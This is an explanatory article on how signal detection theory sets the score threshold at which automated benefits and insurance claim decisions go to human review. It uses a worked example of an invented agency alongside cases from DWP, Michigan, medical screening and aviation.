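# Setting the threshold at which automated decisions go to human review

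## What does a review threshold do?

A review threshold is the score at which an automated system stops deciding cases by itself and passes them to a person. Benefits agencies and insurers use such thresholds because they receive more claims than their staff can read. A computer program gives each claim a numerical score, and the agency or insurer chooses the threshold. Claims on one side of the threshold go through without anyone looking at them, while the rest are flagged, which means a member of staff must open the file.

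An imaginary benefits agency has 100,000 claims to assess. Two percent are improper, meaning that the agency should not pay them as submitted, whether because of fraud or an honest mistake. Each improper claim it pays costs the agency £1,000. A review costs £40. A wrongful refusal, which denies a claimant money they were entitled to, costs £4,000. If the agency reviews nothing, it loses £2 million on its 2,000 improper claims. If it reviews everything, it spends £4 million on reviews. It would do better to pay some claims without review and have staff review the rest, and the threshold determines which claims are reviewed.

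### From a claim to a route

Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent. The system compares her details with patterns in past claims whose outcomes the agency knows, and gives her claim a score of 0.03. This is below the threshold of 0.04, so the system pays her automatically. Her neighbour's claim scores 0.11 and waits in a queue for an official to read it. Some agencies could add a second, much higher threshold above which the system refuses claims automatically. A person would then decide the claims that score between the two thresholds, a range called the review band. The invented agency starts with only the lower threshold.

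Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a system for advances, the payments that tide people over until their first instalment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, describes "high risk" as a score above the relevant threshold. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), a diagram of DWP's fraud checks, shows that payment pauses during the review and that the reviewer's finding is added to the data from which the algorithm learns.

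DWP also states in its record that a human makes all payment decisions. This can be true only of the flagged requests, because DWP compares their payment times in the same record with those of requests "approved automatically" (the median flagged request that a reviewer approves takes one day longer). The model can approve requests but cannot refuse them, so the safeguard protects claimants from automated refusals.

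DWP withholds the model's architecture, but a simpler DWP tool shows how a score can be calculated. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes a program that searches about two million messages a month from Universal Credit recipients for words and phrases that might indicate a pressing risk. The program multiplies what it finds by weights to predict how likely the message is to be urgent, and flags the message as urgent if the result exceeds "the chosen threshold". This flag is unrelated to fraud. An agency can flag any condition it cares about, and the meaning of every error figure depends on which condition it chooses.

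### Suspicion and confidence

Two kinds of score can send a claim to human review. A suspicion score estimates how likely the claim is to be improper, and a high score triggers review. A confidence score estimates how likely the system's own decision is to be right, and a low score triggers review. For example, a system that calculates awards from photographed payslips might give a confidence score of 0.97 for a crisp image and 0.62 for a blurred one. The lower score indicates a greater chance that the system has made an error, but the blur is not evidence about the claimant's honesty.

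A false alarm is a flag on a case that lacks the condition the flag is meant to detect, so the same file can be a false alarm under one score and a success under the other. Suppose a claimant has overstated her rent. The system rightly proposes to refuse the claim as made, but its confidence is only 0.70, so the file goes to a person. That flag succeeded as a test for improper claims but was a false alarm as a test for the system's errors, because the system had made none. Now suppose the system is about to refuse an honest claimant because it misread a payslip. A suspicion flag on this file is a false alarm, but a confidence flag is a success and may save £4,000. An agency's report that its false alarms have fallen is therefore ambiguous unless it says which score it means.

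Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* applies the same theory to whether a signal is present and to observers' confidence in their own judgments. The invented agency uses a suspicion score.

### Four outcomes

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar and noisy communication channels. At the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors, and their colleague Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). The psychologist John Swets borrowed the theory from wartime radar experts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, and then helped bring it into medical diagnosis. Engineers and psychologists have since applied it to baggage screening and alarms. Claims decisions appeared in the literature on the theory quite early.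 *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists among its yes-or-no problems whether an applicant is legally disabled and whether a tax return justifies an audit.

The standard model reduces all the evidence about a case to one number. Cases with the condition tend to have higher numbers than cases without it, but the two groups overlap, so errors are unavoidable. Landy draws each group as a bell curve of the same width and measures the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This distance, called d′ ("d prime"), shows how well the evidence separates the groups. For the invented agency, it is 2. The system turns the evidence into a probability, and the agency flags every claim that scores 0.04 or more. The theory has a formula that gives this threshold from the £40 and the £1,000.

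With those assumptions the 100,000 claims fall out as follows, in rounded numbers.

| | Flagged: a person reviews | Not flagged: paid automatically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 1,480 (hits) | 520 (misses) | 2,000 |
| Sound claims | 8,570 (false alarms) | 89,430 (correct passes) | 98,000 |
| Total | 10,050 | 89,950 | 100,000 |

A false alarm here is not a refusal. The reviewer finds the claim in order and pays it, at a cost of £40 and some delay to the claimant. (This supposes a reviewer who never errs, which is generous.)

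Four figures describe the table, and each has its own denominator:

- The base rate is the share of all claims that are improper: 2,000 of 100,000, or 2%.
- The miss rate is the share of improper claims that get no flag: 520 of 2,000, or 26%. The hit rate is the rest, 74%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that get a flag: 8,570 of 98,000, or 8.7%.
- Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that really are improper: 1,480 of 10,050, or about 15%.

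A calibrated score matches observed frequencies, so about 4% of the claims that score 0.04 turn out to be improper. Calibration lets the agency read 0.04 as a one-in-twenty-five chance that a claim is improper and weigh that chance against a cost in pounds. Precision is well above 4% because the flagged claims are all those scoring 0.04 or higher, including a few that score 0.5 or 0.9.

### The false-alarm rate is not the share of false flags

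In the invented agency, 8,570 sound claims are flagged. These false flags make up 85% of all flags and affect 8.7% of all sound claims. An honest claimant therefore has an 8.7% chance of being sent to review, while an official reviewing flagged claims will find that 85% of them are sound.

Writers often confuse these measures. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three in four warnings were false. Their *Corrigendum* (2009) changed the term to "false alarm ratio". It also reported a survey of 26 articles from the American Meteorological Society's journals that used one term or the other, 10 of which departed from the accepted definitions. *Famous Errors in Statistics*, a guide for practitioners, however, recommends "false alarm rate" for the share of flags that are wrong, the usage that the meteorologists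 withdrew. Because usage differs, readers can be sure which measure is meant only by checking what the author divided by.

In benefits the confusion matters more, because the figures end up in court and in the press. Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a state review of some of them had found the system wrong 93% of the time, which Associated Press (2017) called "an error rate of 93 percent". The figure is the share of reviewed fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of honest claimants who were accused. Calculating the second share, the false-alarm rate, requires the number of honest claims that went through the system. If that number had been a million and the 93% held for all 53,633 findings, some 50,000 people would have been wrongly accused, but the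 false-alarm rate would have been about 5%, which would have sounded tolerable.

DWP's published figures have a similar limit. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of its advances tool, compares groups of claimants on two measures: the share of requests that the model scored as high risk, and the share of those high-risk requests that a reviewer confirmed as fraudulent. The second measure is precision, to the extent that the reviewers were right. Neither measure is a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. An agency that reviews only flagged cases can fill in only the left-hand column of the table. To learn about the right-hand column, it needs a random audit, which is a full check of cases picked by chance.

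DWP also sends reviewers a randomly chosen control group along with the high-risk requests, and it reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as that random sample. If this figure is the ratio of precision to base rate, it is evidence that the score carries information. But precision can't be worked out from the ratio alone. A ratio of three could mean precision of 3% against a base rate of 1%, or 60% against 20%, and the difference matters a good deal to a claimant who is flagged. The invented agency has a ratio of a little over seven, and most of its flags are still false.

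### The ROC curve

If the agency lowers its threshold from 0.04 to 0.01, it catches 91% of improper claims instead of 74%. It also flags 26% of sound claims instead of 8.7%, and the review queue grows from about 10,000 files to about 27,000. If it raises the threshold to 0.10, it flags only 3.2% of sound claims and the queue shrinks to about 4,300 files, but it catches only 56% of improper claims. With the same evidence, the agency can't move the threshold to catch more improper claims without also flagging more sound ones.

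The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, a term from radio engineering, plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with a point for each possible threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so strict that nothing is flagged, and ends in the top right, where everything is. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The invented agency's counts show this flattening. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.04 flags about 360 more improper claims and 5,400 more sound ones, or 15 sound claims for each improper one. Lowering it again to 0.01 flags about 340 more improper claims and 16,750 more sound ones, or nearly 50 sound claims for each improper one.

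A system that scored claims at random would produce a straight diagonal, with the hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The better the evidence separates the two groups, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner. The area under the curve measures this separation, from 0.5 for random scoring to 1 for perfect separation. Swets and colleagues interpret the area as the probability that the score correctly ranks two randomly drawn cases, one with the condition and one without. For the invented agency, the area is 0.92.

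The curve separates the quality of a system from the choice of its threshold, which agencies and their suppliers easily confuse. In a breast screening example from Swets and colleagues, a threshold at a 5% probability of cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. A threshold at 2% finds 95 and falsely flags 50. Under the bell-curve model, the two pairs of rates imply d′ values of 1.68 and 1.64, so they lie on practically the same curve. The lower threshold flags more women but makes the test no better at telling sick from healthy, even though a salesman could present it as a more sensitive test.

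The ROC curve depends only on the order in which the score ranks the cases. If a system halved every probability, its curve would stay the same, but its probabilities would no longer be calibrated. An agency that left its threshold at 0.04 would then flag only claims with a true probability of 0.08 or more. The curve also leaves out the base rate and the £40, £1,000 and £4,000 figures, all of which the agency needs to choose among the points on the curve.

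## How does signal detection theory choose the threshold?

Signal detection theory puts the threshold where the cost of one more flag equals its expected saving. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, describes the general task as turning evidence that varies by degree into a positive or negative decision. For the invented agency, the positive decision is to send a claim to review, and the negative decision is to pay it automatically. We assume for now that the reviewers never make mistakes.

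### The likelihood ratio

The theory starts from the two overlapping bell curves, one for sound claims and one for improper ones. The height of each curve at a given level of evidence shows how often claims of that kind produce that level. The likelihood ratio is the height of the curve for improper claims divided by the height of the curve for sound ones. Swets and colleagues illustrate it with eye pressure as a test for glaucoma. At a pressure of 30 in their drawing, the curve for diseased eyes is about twice as high as the curve for healthy eyes, so the ratio is 2. At a pressure of 20, it is about half as high, so the ratio is 1/2.

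A likelihood ratio of 2 means that the evidence is twice as common among improper claims as among sound ones. Because the invented agency has 49 sound claims for every improper one, a claim with this evidence is still probably sound.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, imagined an observer who watches a varying voltage for a set time and must decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. They concluded that the best receiver computes the likelihood ratio, under any of the usual definitions of "best". The definitions differ only in how high the ratio must be before the observer reports a signal.

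The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve. If the agency lowers its threshold slightly, it flags an extra strip of each bell curve. The hit rate rises by the height of the improper curve times the width of the strip, and the false-alarm rate rises by the height of the sound curve times the same width. Dividing the first rise by the second gives the slope, and the width cancels to leave the ratio of the heights, which is the likelihood ratio.

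### Deriving the rule

Each extra sound claim that the agency flags costs £40 and gains nothing. Each extra improper claim costs £40 to review but saves £1,000, a net gain of £960. The agency should go on lowering the threshold while the gains exceed the costs, and stop where they are equal:

share of claims that are improper × height of improper curve × £960 = share that are sound × height of sound curve × £40

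In the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, an appendix on medical tests, the same balance comes from writing down the total burden of both kinds of error and using calculus to find its minimum. Rearranging the balance gives the likelihood ratio at the best threshold:

0.98/0.02 × 40/960 = 49 × 1/24 = 2.04

Swets and colleagues give the general formula, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox:

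best slope = (probability that the condition is absent / probability that it is present) × (benefit of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)

The threshold should be stricter when the condition is rare, which raises the slope, and more lenient when a miss is costly, which lowers it. The agency should count the £1,000 only once, either as a benefit of catching an improper claim or as a cost of missing it. If it enters the £1,000 as the cost of a miss, the benefit of a hit is minus £40, the price of the review, and the denominator is £960 as before.

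Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, write the formula using differences between costs, which makes this mistake less likely. Their version also shows that the value of a hit depends on what someone can do with it. If a disease has no effective treatment, a missed diagnosis is hardly worse than a correct one, so the test should be strict even though the disease is terrible. Likewise, an agency has little reason to look for improper claims if it can't stop the payments.

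The rule also assumes that the likelihood ratio always rises as the evidence score increases. This holds for two bell curves of equal width. If very low and very high scores were both suspicious, a single threshold would not be enough.

### From a slope to a probability

If their score is calibrated, officials can set the threshold as a probability instead of working with slopes. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds that a claim is improper as the odds before anyone saw the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For the invented agency, the odds beforehand are 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio at the best threshold is 49/24, so the odds there are 1 to 24, a probability of 1 in 25, or 0.04.

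The 49s cancel, leaving only the costs in the threshold, because a calibrated score already contains the base rate. Reviewing a claim with probability *p* of being improper saves £1,000 × *p* on average and costs £40, so the review pays for itself when *p* exceeds 40/1,000, or 0.04. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) states as a theorem that the best threshold for a calibrated model equals the cost parameter, which is 0.04 here. The theorem assumes that the base rate has not changed since the agency built the score, an assumption the next section drops.

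A probability threshold can also be read as the number of false positives worth accepting for each true positive. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 false positives for each true positive. Among claims right at the agency's 4% threshold, there are 24 sound claims for each improper one.

### The example in numbers

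To derive the agency's 10,050 flags from the rule, put the centre of the sound curve at 0 and the centre of the improper curve at 2, measured in standard deviations. For these curves the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 2*x* − 2, where *x* is the evidence. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Set 2*x* − 2 equal to the logarithm of 2.04, which is 0.714. This gives *x* = 1.357.
2. The part of the sound curve above 1.357 is 8.7% of its area, or about 8,570 of 98,000 claims.
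3. The threshold lies 0.643 below the centre of the improper curve, and 74% of that curve is above it, or 1,480 of 2,000 claims.

The 10,050 reviews cost the agency £402,000 and the 520 missed claims cost it £520,000. The total is £922,000, compared with £2 million if the agency reviewed nothing and £4 million if it reviewed everything. The total would be about £1.26 million at a threshold of 0.01 and about £1.05 million at 0.10.

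These figures are optimistic. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, by Scurich, John and Burns, puts the typical range of d′ at 1 to 2, so the invented agency is at the top of the range. The paper reprints a list of values for tests in common use: 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. If the agency's d′ were 1, its threshold would still be 0.04, because the costs have not changed. But even with the best threshold for that weaker score, it would catch only 42% of improper claims while flagging 11% of sound ones, and its total cost would be £1.64 million.

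### Other goals

Minimizing expected cost is one of several goals an agency might choose. The table shows the results of pursuing three others with the same claims and score. Costs in the last column assume £40 for each review and £1,000 for each improper claim missed.

| Goal | Threshold | Improper claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Queue | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 0.04 | 74% | 8.7% | 10,050 | £0.92m |
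| Most decisions correct | 0.50 | 17% | 0.2% | 500 | £1.68m |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 0.069 | 64% | 5% | 6,180 | £0.97m |
| Highest Youden index | 0.02 | 84% | 16% | 17,230 | £1.01m |

Maximising the number of correct decisions treats an unnecessary £40 review and a £1,000 loss as equally bad. The agency would then flag a claim only if it was more likely than not to be improper, and would let five in six improper claims through. It would decide 98.2% of claims correctly, compared with 98% if it flagged nothing and 91% at the cheapest threshold. Swets and colleagues say this goal is not very useful. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* reports that, outside healthcare, accuracy was still the dominant measure for yes-or-no classifiers in papers at three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health.

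An agency may prefer to set a maximum false-alarm rate and catch as many improper claims as that limit allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. If the limit is 5%, the agency can read the hit rate off the ROC curve above 5% on the horizontal axis. Scurich and colleagues note that fixing one error rate avoids stating explicitly what the errors cost. The limit still implies a cost, however. Kaivanto and Steel calculate that when d′ is 2, the slope of the curve at a 5% false-alarm rate is 3.63. For the invented agency, with odds of 49 to 1 against a claim being improper, that slope corresponds to a score of 0.069. If it picked the 5% limit, it would be acting as if each review cost £69.

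The Youden index makes its implied trade-off between misses and false alarms harder to see. It is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. Many medical researchers choose the threshold that maximizes it. Measures such as balanced accuracy are closely related.

 

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that Youden's index gives equal weight to the two error rates, which have different denominators. One missed claim moves the invented agency's miss rate by 1/2,000, while one false alarm moves its false-alarm rate by 1/98,000. The index therefore treats a missed claim as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, although the agency's own costs make it 24 times as bad. William Youden's original article mistakenly claimed that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, and *Context‐Specific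 Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* repeats the claim.

Smits compares two fictitious groups of patients in which a test has identical hit and false-alarm rates, but 25% of one group are ill and 75% of the other. The index selects the same cut-off for both. That cut-off implies that missing one ill patient is as bad as three false alarms in the first group, but that one false alarm is as bad as missing three ill patients in the second. Doctors would not reverse their view of which error is worse just because more of their patients were ill.

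Smits accepts the index in some cases, such as screening for a rare disease, where a heavy weight on misses is reasonable because a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The invented agency's flags resemble that case, which is why the index costs it only £85,000 more than the best threshold. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the index for tuning language models that grade other models' output, because there it measures how well the grades preserve real differences in how common a behaviour is. That reason doesn't apply to an agency that has to route individual claims.

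All four goals assume that claimants don't react to the threshold. Scurich and colleagues found that the US Transportation Security Administration does not use a fixed threshold when it picks passengers for quicker screening. A better score raises a passenger's chance of being picked but doesn't guarantee it, so an attacker can't rely on a pattern. If a benefits agency's threshold leaked, the agency might have the same reason to review some claims that score 0.03.

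### Thresholds that nobody has set

Swets and colleagues wrote in 2000 that forecasters serving commercial clients had used the formula for more than 25 years, but that few other fields had adopted it. Kaivanto and Steel cite a survey of medical articles from 1976 to 1997 that found only 14 that included a cost-benefit ratio in their ROC analysis.

When an organisation leaves the threshold to its staff, they can set it at very different levels, as a US Air Force study from the 1970s suggests. The study, nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel", took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, which reveal flaws through changes in an electric current. Each technician gave a yes or no for each specimen, which produced one point per technician on an ROC graph. Swets and colleagues report that the points covered almost the entire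 usable part of the graph. Some technicians raised hardly any false alarms, while others reported cracks in nearly every specimen that had none.

Swets and colleagues conclude that nobody had any control over the technicians' thresholds. Some of the scatter must also come from skill, because average accuracy varied between bases, with areas under the curve ranging from about 0.55 to 0.95. A single point per person can't fully separate skill from threshold. But a technician with a false-alarm rate near 100% is reporting cracks almost everywhere, which takes a very lenient threshold at any level of skill.

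Swets and colleagues see a similar problem in US Social Security disability claims. Officials ask five questions in turn: whether the applicant is doing substantial paid work, whether the impairment is severe, whether it is on an official list, whether the applicant can do their previous work, and whether they can do any other work. Every question except the one about the list concerns a matter of degree, yet officials must answer each with a yes or no. An applicant who falls just short on one question can lose the claim at that step, however strong the rest of the evidence. Swets and colleagues suggest rating each matter on a scale and combining the ratings into one disability score. The agency could then openly debate where to set the threshold for awarding benefits.

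Swets and colleagues argue that the threshold already moves. Citing official reports from 1997 and 1998, they say that appeals officials allowed about two-thirds of the refused claims that reached them, and made awards at more than twice the initial rate. This is weaker evidence than the crack-detection results, because the technicians all examined the same specimens, whereas people who appeal choose to do so and may bring new medical evidence. Swets and colleagues also suggest that a combined score might be more accurate, but no one tested this.

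### Can an agency price its errors?

The formula requires costs, and many people object to supplying them. A wrongly suspected claimant may miss a rent payment or feel humiliated, and it seems wrong to measure that on the same scale as an official's time. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has said how many safe people a hospital may detain to avoid releasing one who turns violent. Even professionals who accept thresholds disagree widely about them. Swets and colleagues cite a 1986 survey in which 43% of directors of AIDS testing centres would advise a patient against pregnancy once the probability of infection passed 15%, while another 30% would wait until it reached 95%.

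They reply that any threshold implies some set of costs and benefits, so an agency that refuses to state them still assumes them. They add that stating them invites criticism, which can improve them, whereas nobody can argue with an appeal to intuition.

The invented agency's £40 cost for a false alarm covers only the official's time, so it values the delay to an honest claimant at zero. If it valued that delay at £60, a false alarm would cost £100, the threshold would rise from 0.04 to 0.094, and the queue would shrink from 10,050 files to about 4,550. Leaving out the delay would therefore keep more than 5,000 extra claimants under review.

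Smits says that decision-makers need only a rough idea of which error matters more, and this is nearly true for the agency's budget. The 5% limit and the Youden index imply review costs of £69 and £20, respectively, but their total costs differ by less than £40,000. The choice between them matters far more for honest claimants, because the 5% limit sends 4,900 of them to review and the Youden index sends about 15,550.

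But the reply is weaker than it may seem. Kaivanto and Steel stress that the implied values are a reconstruction. They would justify the threshold, but the people who set it may not have had them in mind. The implied values also depend on the base rate. If the invented agency kept its 5% limit and its base rate fell to 1%, the implied cost of a review would drop from £69 to £35, even though nobody at the agency had changed their mind.

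Even when a price exists, someone must still decide whose costs it should include. Kaivanto and Steel describe a 1971 study of tuberculosis diagnosis that derived its cost ratio by questioning physicians. The factors included the value of a correct diagnosis to the patient, to society, and to the physician's own self-esteem and reputation with colleagues. A benefits agency that asked only its finance department would likewise get a precise but partial answer.

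Someone may accept that every threshold implies a price but deny that the agency is entitled to trade one person's hardship for another's savings. Arithmetic can't refute that view, but the theory can accommodate it. The agency can cap the share of honest claimants it sends to review, then choose the threshold with the lowest cost among those that meet the cap. With a cap of 5%, the invented agency would have to raise its threshold from 0.04 to 0.069, which would cost it about £48,000 more a year if it assesses its 100,000 claims annually.

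## What happens when the base rate changes?

A threshold that suits an agency this year may not suit it next year, because the share of improper claims can change. For example, a clearer form might prevent honest mistakes, a recession might bring in people who have never claimed before, or a gang might find a loophole. We assume for now that only the proportions change, and that improper and sound claims each look the same as they did last year. If the agency then leaves its threshold alone, its false-alarm rate and miss rate stay the same, but the precision of its flags and the number of improper claims it misses both change.

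### The same threshold at three base rates

Suppose the invented agency keeps flagging claims at the level of evidence that gave a score of 0.04 when 2% of claims were improper. It still flags 74% of improper claims and 8.7% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 claims at three base rates.

| Base rate | Improper claims flagged | Improper claims missed | Sound claims flagged | Queue | Precision |
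|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 370 | 130 | 8,700 | 9,070 | 4% |
| 2% | 1,480 | 520 | 8,570 | 10,050 | 15% |
| 8% | 5,920 | 2,080 | 8,040 | 13,960 | 42% |

An honest claimant has the same 8.7% chance of a review in every row, but the officials reviewing the queue would find something wrong with one file in 25 at the lowest base rate and two in five at the highest. The length of the queue is a poor guide to the number of improper claims, which rises sixteenfold from the top row to the bottom while the queue grows by about half.

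Bayes' theorem explains the pattern. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is improper by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is about 8.5 here. The probability that a flagged claim is improper is therefore 4% if the odds start at 1 to 199, and 42% if they start at 8 to 92.

As the base rate falls, precision falls but its ratio to the base rate rises, from 5.3 at a base rate of 8% to 7.4 at 2% and 8.2 at 0.5%. An agency that reports only how much better its flags are than random selection, as DWP does for its advances model, could therefore announce an improvement in a year when a larger share of its flags were false.

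Real systems produce figures much like the invented agency's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised an alert in 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without. Its precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. If the alert rates stayed the same, precision would be 36% in a ward where 10% of patients developed sepsis and about 5% in a ward where 1% did.

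The same evaluation shows that risk can vary within one institution. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. In the first two hours, 13.6% of the model's predictions reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A benefits agency may likewise have one base rate for new claims and another for renewals, and the average of the two would be inaccurate for both groups.

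### HIV tests, luggage scanners and collision alarms

Swets and colleagues describe thresholds that stayed fixed while the base rate varied more than a thousandfold. Manufacturers of HIV blood tests chose the thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests for diagnosis, and they did not vary by population. Estimated infections per 100,000 people were 30 among low-risk blood donors, 95 among high-risk donors, 150 among military recruits and 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics.

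One widely used HIV test flagged 92% of infected samples and 5% of uninfected ones. If those rates held everywhere, about one in 180 positive results would be correct among low-risk blood donors, compared with 94% at the methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that if the costs of errors were also the same everywhere, the best slope on the ROC curve would range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinics. But the costs differed too, since throwing away a pint of good blood does much less harm than wrongly telling someone that they may have HIV.

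A second test helps less than one might expect when the condition is rare. Swets and colleagues cite a 1991 calculation for a company that screens its employees, about 0.3% of whom are infected. Anyone who tests positive takes a more expensive confirmatory test. With the College of American Pathologists' estimates of error rates for the best tests, someone who is positive on both has a 13% chance of being infected, so six out of seven people with two positive results do not have the virus. The two results together raise the odds about fiftyfold. At a methadone clinic that would have made infection about 98% certain. (The calculation describes the tests of its time, and nobody should apply the 13% to current ones.)

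The most extreme case in Swets and colleagues is a detector of plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for airline luggage. It would flag 95% of bags with explosives and 5% of those without. A 1989 estimate was that it would produce five million false alarms for each true one, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would still have left 50,000 false alarms for each true one.

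Even with these numbers, the detector may have been a good idea, because low precision can be acceptable when a miss is terrible. If opening a bag costs £10, finding one bomb costs £50 million, which may be less than the cost of losing an airliner and everyone on it. That figure assumes inspectors still notice a bomb after opening millions of harmless bags, which is doubtful.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that even a collision alarm with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate may seldom be right, because collisions are so rare. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of imminent collisions and gives a false warning in one of every 1,000 harmless approaches to another car. If one approach in 100,000 would end in a crash, about one warning in 100 is genuine. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) made the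 same point about automated detectors in general, including very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds.

Buyers can worsen the problem by leaving the false-alarm rate out of the contract. According to Swets and colleagues, purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning the false-alarm rate, and manufacturers complied. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the devices badly distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. A benefits agency that buys a scoring system should specify both rates, but it also needs an estimate of its own base rate to predict the system's precision.

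### Re-setting the threshold

An agency that knows its base rate has changed can use the formula again with the same costs. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds against a claim being improper are 199 to 1, and the best likelihood ratio rises from 2.04 to 199/24, or 8.3. At 8%, the odds are 11.5 to 1, and the best ratio falls to 0.48.

| Base rate | Improper claims flagged | Improper claims missed | Sound claims flagged | Queue | Precision | Total cost | Cost at the old threshold |
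|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 240 (48%) | 260 | 1,970 (2%) | 2,210 | 11% | £0.35m | £0.49m |
| 2% | 1,480 (74%) | 520 | 8,570 (8.7%) | 10,050 | 15% | £0.92m | £0.92m |
| 8% | 7,310 (91%) | 690 | 24,260 (26%) | 31,570 | 23% | £1.95m | £2.64m |

When improper claims become rare, the best threshold misses about half of them. Keeping the old threshold would waste money, because it would take 6,860 more reviews, costing £274,000, to catch another 130 improper claims worth £130,000. It would be only about £7,000 cheaper than paying every claim without review. The missed claims could still look like negligence in an auditor's report.

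When improper claims become common, the agency should flag nearly a third of the claims it receives. This adds 17,610 reviews compared with keeping the old threshold. They cost £704,000 and, if the agency has the staff to do them, stop another £1.39 million of improper payments. Precision is 23%, rather than the 42% it would have been without the change, so a manager who wanted precise flags would leave the threshold alone and forgo that gain.

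This adjustment triples honest claimants' chance of a review, from 8.7% to 26%, although they have done nothing differently. A cap on the false-alarm rate would protect them, but its cost depends heavily on the base rate. The 5% cap that costs about £48,000 at a base rate of 2% would cost about £1.33 million at 8%, because it stops the agency from lowering its threshold when unsound claims are most common. At a base rate of 0.5%, the cap costs nothing, since the best threshold already flags only 2% of sound claims.

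### Correcting the score

A calibrated score has the old base rate built into it. After the base rate changes, the system may go on giving 0.04 to the same kind of claim, but 4% of those claims will no longer turn out to be improper. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, address this problem for any program that sorts cases into classes and estimates the probability of each class. The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. The evidence in the file has not changed, so the likelihood ratio stays the same, and the agency only has to replace the old starting odds with the new ones:

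corrected odds = odds from the score × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A claim's score of 0.04 corresponds to odds of 1 to 24. The base-rate odds were 1 to 49 and are now 1 to 199, at the new base rate of 0.5%. The corrected odds are therefore 1/24 × 49/199, or about 0.0103, which is a probability of 0.0102.

The same correction can be written with probabilities. If *p* is the old score, *b* the old base rate and *c* the new one, then

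corrected score = *p*(*c*/*b*) / [*p*(*c*/*b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/(1 − *b*)]

With the numbers above, the numerator is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, the second term of the denominator is 0.96 × 1.0153 = 0.9747, and the result is again 0.0102. A claim that was once worth reviewing now has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of being improper, and reviewing it would cost £40 to save about £10 on average. If the base rate had risen to 8% instead, the corrected score would be 0.15.

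After the correction, the agency can keep its threshold of 0.04, which depends only on the costs. If it leaves the scores uncorrected, it has to move the threshold to 0.145 for a base rate of 0.5%, or to 0.0097 for 8%. Both methods flag the same claims.

Saerens and colleagues point out that a program may have learned from data with an unrepresentative base rate, as happens in medical studies that recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people. A supplier might train a benefits model on equal numbers of improper and sound claims to give it many examples of improper claims, which are scarce. The resulting scores would be calibrated for a population in which half of all claims are improper. If the invented agency applied its threshold of 0.04 to those scores without correcting them, it would flag 72% of its sound claims.

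### Estimating the new base rate

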